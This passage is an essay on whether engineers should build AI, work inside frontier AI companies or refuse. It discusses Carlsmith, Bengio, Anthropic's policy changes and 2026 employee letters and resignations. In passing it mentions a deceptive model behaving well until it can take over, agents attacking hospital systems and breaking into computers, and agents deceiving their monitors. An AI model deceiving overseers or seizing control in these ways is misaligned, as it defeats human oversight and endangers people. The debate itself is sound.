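Safety research could also increase the danger by preventing the accidents that would persuade people to stop. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that each accident prevented may make a ban on dangerous AI research less likely. If only a ban can save humanity, making today's models safer could be a mistake.

Treated as a simple calculation, this argument has alarming results. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people but raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and that a ban would lower the risk of extinction by ten points. The accident would then save 8 million lives in expectation, and the same calculation would justify causing it deliberately. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must think either that the numbers are unreliable or that people may not sacrifice strangers for such a chance. Both objections seem right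 to me in principle, but the second matters more because better forecasting wouldn't remove it.

Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to push for new policy when an accident happens. They do not support causing accidents, or standing by when one has a responsibility to prevent them. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that this strategy would work. Companies may describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a very large one may leave nobody able to respond. A deceptive model might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, so there would be no warning. And people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they called for a ban.

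Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to build support for a ban, and suggest that this may mean letting automation happen quickly. Matuschak would refuse to build the products that this strategy depends on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that protests against automation have usually delayed rather than stopped it, as with the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. Unrest in one country may also have little effect on policy in another, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy grows more dependent on it.

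Engineers can prevent accidents without hiding the danger. If a safeguard stops an agent from attacking a hospital's computers, the company can publish what the agent tried to do. A near miss may alarm people less than a disaster, but it gives them evidence of the danger without harming anyone. Safety work is more likely to make people complacent when companies fix such faults quietly, so safety researchers have good reason to insist on publication.

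### Whether people who abstain must also help

Turning down capabilities work avoids adding to the danger but doesn't reduce it. Matuschak is wary of moral theories that create strong duties to help, because there are many other worthwhile things he could do. He had not found a safety project that suited his abilities, but decided to spend more time looking and to consider making material that explains AI to the public.

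This seems a reasonable minimum. Abstaining doesn't by itself create a duty to help, and it would be odd if an engineer who refused to build AI owed more than an equally able engineer who had never considered building it. A general duty to prevent great harm, like Singer's, would apply to both. People who have already advanced AI may owe something extra, much as someone who helps cause an accident has a stronger duty than a passer-by to help the injured.

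A duty to help must also allow for the possibility of doing harm. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* suggests that researchers consider moving into policy work or donating to organisations that do it. Policy work suits people who write or negotiate well, but a gifted experimentalist may achieve little there. Safety jobs inside AI companies raise further questions about access and influence. Someone who has looked seriously and found no useful role can still abstain without failing in a duty.

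### Ordering kinds of work

People can compare indirect contributions by directness, reach and likely use by others. Directness depends on how many decisions other people must make before the work leads to a more capable model. Reach is the number of people, or the amount of money, that the work influences. Likely use is what people who don't share the maker's aims will probably do with the work.

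Habryka guesses, though he is very unsure, that a dollar invested in AI applications speeds up advanced AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at building it. On that guess, a reading start-up that attracts $10 million speeds up AI as much as $1 million given to a frontier laboratory. Mowshowitz, as quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, also worries more about core capabilities work than about applications, and as much about funding that work as about doing it. But the more promising an application is, the more it worries him, because its success brings in money for further capabilities work.

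The table runs roughly from the work most likely to speed up AI to the work least likely to.

| Kind of work | Directness | Reach | Likely use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models, or funding their training | Very high | Very wide | Rivals copy methods that succeed |
| Publishing a safety method that makes models more useful | High | Potentially every developer | Companies adopt it to improve their products |
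| Launching a popular application, or promoting models to a large audience | Low | Wide | Start-ups copy it and investors fund them |
| Publishing research on how models work internally | Medium | Mostly researchers | Some developers may use it to improve models |
| Making models less able to recognise safety tests | Low | Mostly safety teams | Few commercial uses |
| Building a private tool for three friends | Very low | Three people | Almost none |

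This order reflects only how much each kind of work speeds up AI. A safety method near the top may still be worth publishing if it reduces the danger enough, and a popular application would need some other benefit to justify it. The gaps between neighbouring rows are uncertain, and a very successful application could speed up AI more than a minor safety method.

People can often reduce a project's risk without abandoning it. A designer can release a tool to a small group, and a researcher can share a sensitive result with a few safety teams before deciding whether to publish it. Someone training a frontier model has much less room to do this, because the purpose of the work is to make the model more capable.

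## Whether to work inside an AI company to reduce the danger

Much of the research into whether the strongest AI models are safe happens inside the companies that train them, because outsiders seldom get the same access. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of AI for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and moved to Anthropic in November 2025. He explains why he went and answers the main objections in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

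Carlsmith took the job at Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks the company itself could play an important part in that. He doesn't believe that better medicine or faster economic growth could justify building superintelligence with present knowledge. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. An engineer could agree with all of this and refuse to work there, but Carlsmith thinks some people should join.

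### The case for joining

Carlsmith helps write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He himself raises the objection that a rule against taking over the world is easy to write but hard to make a model obey. If most of the danger comes from models that don't follow their instructions, better instructions will do little to reduce it.

Carlsmith has some sympathy with this objection but thinks the work is still worth trying. A model could cause a disaster by following badly chosen instructions exactly, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Many cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and the document's wording may affect what a model does in them. The document can also restrict how powerful people use the model. These are good reasons to think the work is useful, but they don't show that it does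 much about the problem that worries Carlsmith most, which is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system follow any instructions at all.

He also expects to learn a lot. He had been writing from a distance about how to solve alignment, and wanted to work with the people most likely to carry out his plans to find out what the plans had missed. 80,000 Hours gives a similar reason for doing safety research at a frontier company, where researchers may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues.

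Carlsmith's more general argument is that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. He accepts that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but one person's work can have the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 2,000 employees and does 2,000 units of harm a year, an average of one unit per employee. A safety researcher might also add one unit, by making the models easier to sell and the company more respectable. If the research prevents three units, the researcher reduces harm by two units overall, but if it prevents only half a unit, the researcher adds to the harm, quite possibly while believing that the work does good.

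Working at an AI company may be wrong even if it does more good than harm. Carlsmith says he won't fully settle that question, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that safety researchers he knows at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work there. That intuition is weak evidence, because it is about people he likes and is about to join. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity supports him better, because it allows someone to contribute to a wrong for a good enough reason, provided they admit that they are contributing. Carlsmith does admit it, writing that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should directly face the company's possible role in a catastrophe.

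### What joining does for the company

Carlsmith's first reply to the worry about strengthening a harmful organisation is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He says a frontier company is unusually well placed to publish alignment research on the latest models, show the public how they misbehave, support sensible regulation and switch its staff to safety research at the right time. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

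Carlsmith warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Some might be training models for OpenAI. Others might be testing models for a government or teaching the next generation of safety researchers, in which case that world looks better than it first seems. Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm, but he doesn't think his decision depends on it, since his own work could be worthwhile either way.

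Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. Working together, they may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise their employer, and other organisations have too few of them. He calls this a real concern but says he is mostly accepting the harm, because the particular work he wants to do is best done there. Joe Benton instead left Anthropic for METR, the non-profit that reviewed the company's risk report. His *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Outside evaluators still depend on the companies for access, so they benefit from having a few sympathetic people inside.

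A well-known critic who joins an AI company may lead other people to trust it more than they should. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by listing his disagreements with Anthropic. He thinks he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, and suspects he would have pushed harder for regulation. He thinks the company was wrong to use secret agreements that stopped people criticising it, a practice it has since abandoned. He also mentions evidence that some early investors believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of capabilities.

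Carlsmith's post is more candid than most job announcements. But few politicians or job applicants will read a long post with 25 footnotes, and many more will hear only that someone famous for writing about AI takeover now works at Anthropic. To correct that impression, he would have to keep disagreeing in public after he joined. He says he won't feel obliged to defend the company's conduct, or to speak up each time he objects to it.

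### What the job does to the person

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people who join AI companies to make them safer gradually change themselves instead of the companies. This could happen without anyone trying to persuade them, as they make friends who would lose their jobs if AI development paused, learn which worries sound naive in meetings, and get used to small compromises.

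Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote on leaving that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the organisation. Jacob Coxon told Time that people at Anthropic had become almost resigned to the race and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

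This evidence comes mostly from people who quit, who are the most likely to describe the company as a bad influence. Those who stayed may have changed their minds because they learned something. Carlsmith plans to keep talking to people with other views, but he won't rule out that what he learns at Anthropic will bring him closer to his colleagues. That is reasonable, but if he does change his mind, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he was persuaded for good reasons or bad ones. 80,000 Hours thinks employees are unlikely to reverse their views completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it still advises them to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

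Money makes the problem worse. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, the interviewer notes that Anthropic recently became the first AI lab to sell shares to the public, which made many of its employees millionaires and some of them billionaires. Shares can distort judgement more than a salary does, because they may fall in value if the company delays a model for safety reasons, while salaries stay the same. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its equity lose value, though he recognised that some risk would remain. He also pointed out that people with influence over safety decisions can most directly affect the trade-off between safety and share value, so the employees who most need to be impartial have the most opportunity to act in their own interest.

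Companies can also limit what employees say. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated an agreement that requires the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. He still expects some friction, and says that being unable to write as he wishes would be a strong reason to leave. A philosopher with a large readership can get such terms more easily than a new graduate. Restrictions may also continue after an employee leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed.

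### A careful company in a race

A similar argument to Carlsmith's, but about whole companies rather than one employee, is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be a developer that takes the danger seriously, and that such a developer has to stay at the frontier to have any effect. Coxon reported this reasoning at Anthropic. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him as saying people there believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

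The writer Scott Alexander defends a version of this plan in *Against SURA*, which opposes the idea that people who fear AI must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen. As a fallback, he wants careful companies to build dangerous AI with as long a lead as they can get, spend the lead making it safe, and release it just before a careless rival catches up.

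An example with invented numbers shows what the plan depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company gets to superintelligence first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out of the race, the risk is 20 per cent. If it competes and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the risk falls:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 per cent

So competing helps as long as speeding up the race adds less than four percentage points of risk. But a company that has to keep up with careless rivals may become less careful itself. If that raises its own risk from 10 to 17 per cent, the total is 18.8 per cent, and competing helps only if the faster race adds less than 1.2 points.

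People disagree about how well a careful company would do. In an exchange quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander gives a really good version of the plan more than a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect any company to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, suspects that even a workable plan would fail because the companies would carry it out badly. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence makes the 90 per cent estimate hard to believe, at least for existing companies.

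Anthropic once committed, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if it could not keep the risks of a more capable model under control. 80,000 Hours thinks this policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar frameworks within about a year. That is good evidence for what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the leader's safety practices.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It still promised to delay in some circumstances, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

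Anthropic's reason has some merit, because in the example a company that pauses while its rivals carry on gives up some of its 40 per cent chance of winning. But the pledge was one of the things that made the company careful, so without it there is less reason to put the company's own risk at 10 per cent. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead may also have no effect in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

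Anthropic gave much the same reason in June, when it wrote that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* calls this logic circular and impossible to disprove. But evidence that rivals would also slow down, or that Anthropic's lead makes nobody safer, would disprove it. The column is right, though, that Amodei hasn't explained how racing harder would bring the rest of the industry along.

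Carlsmith counts support for regulation among the good things a frontier company can do. In late 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Wiblin, criticises it in detail. To stop a company from training a model, the Commerce Secretary would have had to prove in a single Washington court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from making companies publish their safety plans or report incidents, which Wiblin says would have undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

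Amodei answered the critics by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at its own expense. It had supported a Californian AI safety law, held back a powerful model called Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. The Californian law is an odd example, since the draft bill would probably have overridden much of it. On this record, Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but whether it would give up its place at the frontier is much less clear. Carlsmith himself is wary of any case for joining that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

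Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in about September 2026, thinks the argument also harms the people who hold it. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report, describes an open letter that Zarkesh sent to former colleagues on 1 December. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, which gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, above all OpenAI. Zarkesh had described the culture as a hive mind while still working there, but only later saw how distrust might turn possible partners into enemies. Zarkesh urges Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to talk to each other more.

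In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic's research, its work on regulation, the sacrifices it has made for safety and its habit of hiring altruistic people. But Zarkesh was no longer convinced that the company's existence made the world better, and grew more doubtful after leaving, through conversations with hundreds of people in AI and the media.

Zarkesh's point about incentives is serious, because the case for a careful company depends on how much worse the others are. In the example, if the careless company's risk were 12 per cent instead of 20, competing would lower the total by only 0.8 percentage points, and a slightly faster race would cancel the benefit. There is some evidence that the rivals could be persuaded to slow down. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But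 that was only a statement at a meeting, made while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's staff have good reasons to distrust their rivals, but they would also find it hard to stop if those reasons went away.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Alexander's careful plan with a tweet calling more or less openly for American dominance, and finds the same reasoning in both: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. The two groups might behave very differently after winning, but outsiders, including rival governments, see only a company going as fast as it can, and have the same reason to speed up in either case.

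### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. His open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He begins by admitting that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time, because he needed to believe it to keep doing work he loved. After ChatGPT, he could no longer believe it. Bengio was a professor throughout those years, so his example suggests that people can deceive themselves about the risks of AI even if they own no shares in an AI company.

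He says he is not judging those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their efforts are not slowing the race enough. Safety work sometimes conflicts with what he describes as a company's main goal for it, making the next model easier to ship. Company heads talk about the danger and ask for regulation, but he doesn't expect enough regulation in time, and he thinks they don't act like people who believe they have a choice. He rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each American company must beat the others, because he sees no evidence that any of them is prepared to build AI safely.

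Bengio also offers his readers another place to work. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that follows people's safety instructions and doesn't scheme against them. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio writes that it and similar groups lack time and people. Some readers will discount the letter because he is recruiting as well as arguing. Having this option also makes his request more reasonable, since he isn't asking anyone to give up safety research.

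In the later CBS News interview, he said that even people working on safety at the companies were "in some ways" contributing to the danger.

In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026), Yair Halberstadt argues against refusing alignment jobs at AI companies. Halberstadt accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether today's alignment methods do more good than harm, since companies need them to release a model and the methods may not work on superintelligence. But Halberstadt thinks this has no bearing on whether to take the job. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if one person declines, someone equally good will take the job and might not care about extinction at all. Halberstadt would rather it go to someone who will choose research that could still work on much stronger systems over research that hides the faults of existing ones.

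This argument supports taking a safety post better than it supports taking most jobs, because it depends on how the employee would use the freedom to choose projects, and it fails if managers choose them. If safety researchers are as scarce as Todd suggested, then when one leaves, the company loses more of its safety work but also finds it harder to release its next model.

People who stayed at Anthropic concede a surprising amount in their replies. In his response to Coxon's resignation, Hubinger said that the company was "trying its best" and that its present models posed little risk, but he didn't explain why a company with no plan for superintelligence should carry on. Carlsmith gave a fuller answer in a post written almost a year before Bengio's letter. He supports capability restraint, meaning a deliberate slowdown, usually by agreement. But he thinks people also need to make progress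 on safety, since the purpose of a slowdown is to allow time for that work. He also thinks the companies themselves can use some of the best ways of promoting restraint, such as sharing credible evidence of danger.

Bengio and Carlsmith therefore agree that no company is ready and that safety research has to continue. They disagree about where to do it, and the best place probably depends on the research. Someone who studies how the newest agents deceive their monitors needs access to those agents, which often only the company that built them has. Someone developing a different way to train AI may do it just as well at LawZero or a university, without helping to sell the current models. Bengio's argument is strong for the second researcher, and it would be stronger for the first if governments or non-profits could get full access to unreleased models.

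### Which jobs reduce the danger

80,000 Hours gives the most detailed advice on particular jobs, though its main text dates from August 2024. It recommends four kinds of work inside frontier companies: technical safety research, some governance research, designing the rules for releasing models safely, and information security. It thinks people can do good in these jobs even if the company as a whole makes things worse. Security is the clearest case, because preventing the theft of a dangerous model is useful however irresponsible its owner is.

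It advises against most other jobs, from designing larger models to marketing and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. A job title can be a poor guide to how much good the work does. Someone in operations who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company may do a lot of good. A governance researcher may end up helping the company write the rules for itself and its competitors. 80,000 Hours warned about this conflict of interest two years before Anthropic circulated its draft bill.

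Some of the advice is out of date, because 80,000 Hours cited Anthropic's scaling policy as an example of what a responsible company could do for the whole industry, and Anthropic has since removed the policy's central promise. The advice to look at what a company spends and signs, more than at what its staff say about it, has held up better. So has the warning from 80,000 Hours that it had heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try out for other roles. An applicant who agrees may end up doing the capabilities work they meant to avoid.

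80,000 Hours also surveyed people it considers experts, once on whether to take jobs that advance capabilities and twice for its general review. The respondents disagreed, and the organisation describes many of the questions as still highly debated. Some warned against joining at all, because employees can change their minds for bad reasons under the influence of the people around them. The anonymous adviser who counted one more researcher as one part in 6,000 was more encouraging about doing capabilities work first to learn from it.

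That adviser assumed that the harm of speeding AI up a little now is much smaller than the benefit of being well placed when the critical period arrives. This was plausible when the critical period seemed many years away. Benton now expects that we may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. Someone who joins a capabilities team in December 2026 and plans to move to safety after three years of training may finish too late to use that training. Someone who already has the skills has even less reason to put off safety work.

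### Signs of influence, and reasons to leave

Many insiders justify staying by saying they have influence, so they need some way to tell whether they do. Being in the room when managers discuss a release is weak evidence, and so is a friendly reply to a memo. Better evidence would be a case where the company changed its plans after the employee objected, even though the change required a real sacrifice.

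Staff acting together have probably had this kind of influence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response. The companies also had their own reasons to stop and investigate, since they had just learned that their models were breaking into other people's computers. The episode doesn't show that any one signatory made a difference, but it is evidence that executives listen to their researchers. One reason, Wiblin suggests, is that companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys.

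People working on safety inside an AI company can check the resources they receive more easily than they can judge the leadership's motives. OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on how to align superintelligence. Several senior safety staff left in the spring of 2024, reportedly because the team had not received it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Members of that team could have compared the computing power they had with the amount the company had promised.

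Someone with an important title at an AI company can describe a model's faults accurately for the public and still be unable to make the company fix them. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, which sounds like a job with a lot of power over what the company released. When he resigned in the autumn of 2026, he wrote in a statement quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough, and that people needed to look deeper than particular rules or laws, at the companies' culture.

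80,000 Hours adds that criticism carries much more weight from someone who is very good at their job, and recommends spending nearly all of one's working time on doing it well. A capabilities engineer who follows this advice does a great deal of harmful work so that their criticism of it will be taken seriously, and their influence would have to be large to make up for that. A safety researcher who follows it gains influence by doing useful work, which is another reason to treat the two kinds of job differently.

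Because a job can change what people think, it is best to decide what would count as failure before starting. An applicant could write down their estimate of the risk, what they expect to have changed after a year, and what would make them resign, then give a copy to a friend with no stake in the company. Halberstadt recommends setting red lines in public so that they are easier to act on. If nothing has changed after a year, a new explanation of why influence takes longer than expected should not be enough to justify another year.

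Carlsmith says he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't say what would show that the time had come, and one of the first commenters on his post asks him what would. An insider who believes the company may someday need to drop out should have at least a rough answer, such as the company training a stronger model after its own safety team had reported that it couldn't tell whether the last one was hiding its aims.

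An employee can have reason to leave without judging the whole company, for example if managers have moved them from safety research to making models more capable and won't move them back, or if the company wants them to sign a safety report they believe is misleading. Leaving is much easier for someone who has savings and some friends outside the industry than for someone who has bought a house on the expected value of their shares, which is why 80,000 Hours tells people to be ready to quit from the day they start.

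## Refusing in public and refusing together

An engineer who resigns without saying why takes away only their own labour. In the earlier example of a 5,000-person project, one such resignation delayed a dangerous system by 47 minutes. Explaining the decision in public may also change what colleagues, voters and politicians do, which could matter far more than the lost work, provided people believe the explanation and can act on it.

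People have most reason to believe a refusal when the person refusing gives up a lot. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) gives the economic rule that a signal means something when sending it and imitating it both require a large sacrifice. Signals that require little sacrifice can still work when several people send them. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He writes that once a few people have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice only to get hired. Someone who turns down a frontier company has no such motive, and can explain the refusal to the recruiter in a sentence.

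### Four refusals by scientists

In January 1947, long before he wrote about machines that outpace their makers, Norbert Wiener publicly refused to help with guided missiles. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter to an engineer at an aircraft company who had asked for one of his wartime papers for missile work. Wiener would not send it, and said he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of militarists. He admitted that the engineer could find the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was only a protest. Albert Einstein praised him, but missile development continued.

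Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had dropped their programme, and was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. The project tested a bomb in July 1945. Rotblat became influential later as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control from 1957.

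In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment.

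Biologists made a similar decision about mirror life in December 2024. A mirror bacterium would consist of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. In *Science*, 38 researchers recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. Nobody was within a decade of making one, so it is too early to say whether biologists will keep to the decision.

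The two collective refusals changed what researchers did, while the two individual ones had no visible effect on the weapons. The number of people refusing can't fully explain the difference, since Berg's group had only eleven members. The group asked for something narrow and temporary that any laboratory could do at once. The few people able to do the experiments mostly knew one another, and no company yet made money from the technique. Mirror life has no customers either. Frontier AI companies would have to hold back their main product, so these cases give little reason for optimism about AI, though they do suggest that researchers can stop each other more easily before an industry exists.

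### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and no signer promised to stop working. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks many people who signed would not have supported an immediate slowdown, and that this wording allowed them to sign.

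Reports of the number of signers differ because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's page later showed 1,171, Mowshowitz gave 1,224 the day after publication, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave 1,324. According to an early tally quoted by Mowshowitz, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. For comparison, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees signed an earlier letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them.

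John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A researcher who privately wants a slowdown may keep quiet because everyone else seems content. After the letter, each signer knew that hundreds of colleagues shared the worry, and that those colleagues knew it too. People need this common knowledge before they can act together. The anonymous signers, nearly a quarter of the total on the first day, contributed less to it because their colleagues couldn't identify them.

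The letter was a weak signal, though. Amodei and Pachocki signed it and both their companies endorsed it, so most signers risked little. Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately.

### The August halt

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training. Nolan links the pause partly to the letter, but OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the letter. It instead cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

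OpenAI had also begun pausing before the letter came out, stopping some of its models' research runs immediately after the attack. According to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), Altman described a pause in testing on a podcast released the same day as the letter. The letter may have made a longer halt easier to defend, but the attack would probably have forced OpenAI to stop and repair its defences anyway.

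The halt was also narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August, as was much of the work on Astra, but smaller runs continued. Liu (2026), in the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, adds that Altman still expected to launch a new model soon and thought the pause would affect only later ones. Liu also reports a suspicion, which outsiders can't easily dismiss, that a company could cite safety as its reason for stopping a run that was going badly. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September.

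If the pause had delayed all of OpenAI's work by two weeks, it would have had the same effect as about 430 departures in the earlier example. The pause covered only part of the work, so the delay was probably shorter. Even so, a single decision by executives may have slowed development more than hundreds of resignations would have.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he writes that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thinks only extraordinary confidence that no better course exists would justify rushing to solve alignment during a race, and he believes a better course does exist. In his view, the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American companies more feasible, and preventing a global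 race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

He asks other researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He does not claim that his own absence will slow anyone down. His question is a better answer to the replaceability defence than insisting that he is hard to replace. One researcher can't stop the work, but it looks inevitable partly because so many researchers treat it that way.

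Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to raise their value. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would make it do so later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he believes about the AI race, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had already done something wrong.

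The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, the business editor Nick Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike as he was leaving OpenAI in 2024, and roughly a million for Mrinank Sharma's in February. Leike and Sharma were more senior and said much the same thing. Unlike them, Coxon had immediate public support from colleagues who stayed, and he was writing when most Americans had turned against new data centres. Lichtenberg also suggests that repetition played a part, because people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whether or not it is true.

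So the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right, and it gives the next person to resign little reason to expect one as large. But the attention did have consequences. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some workers inside the companies began urging executives to pause.

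### The executives' proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned, but he gives two other reasons for writing it: the Hugging Face attack and the sharp acceleration of AI progress since the summer. He had also signed the July letter. Altman agreed with him within hours and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Coxon's resignation may have affected the essay's timing, and probably affected how many people read it, but executives were already considering the idea.

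Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. In his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would negotiate with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Il Foglio considers that commitment credible because it places a burden on the company, and points out that the other two steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

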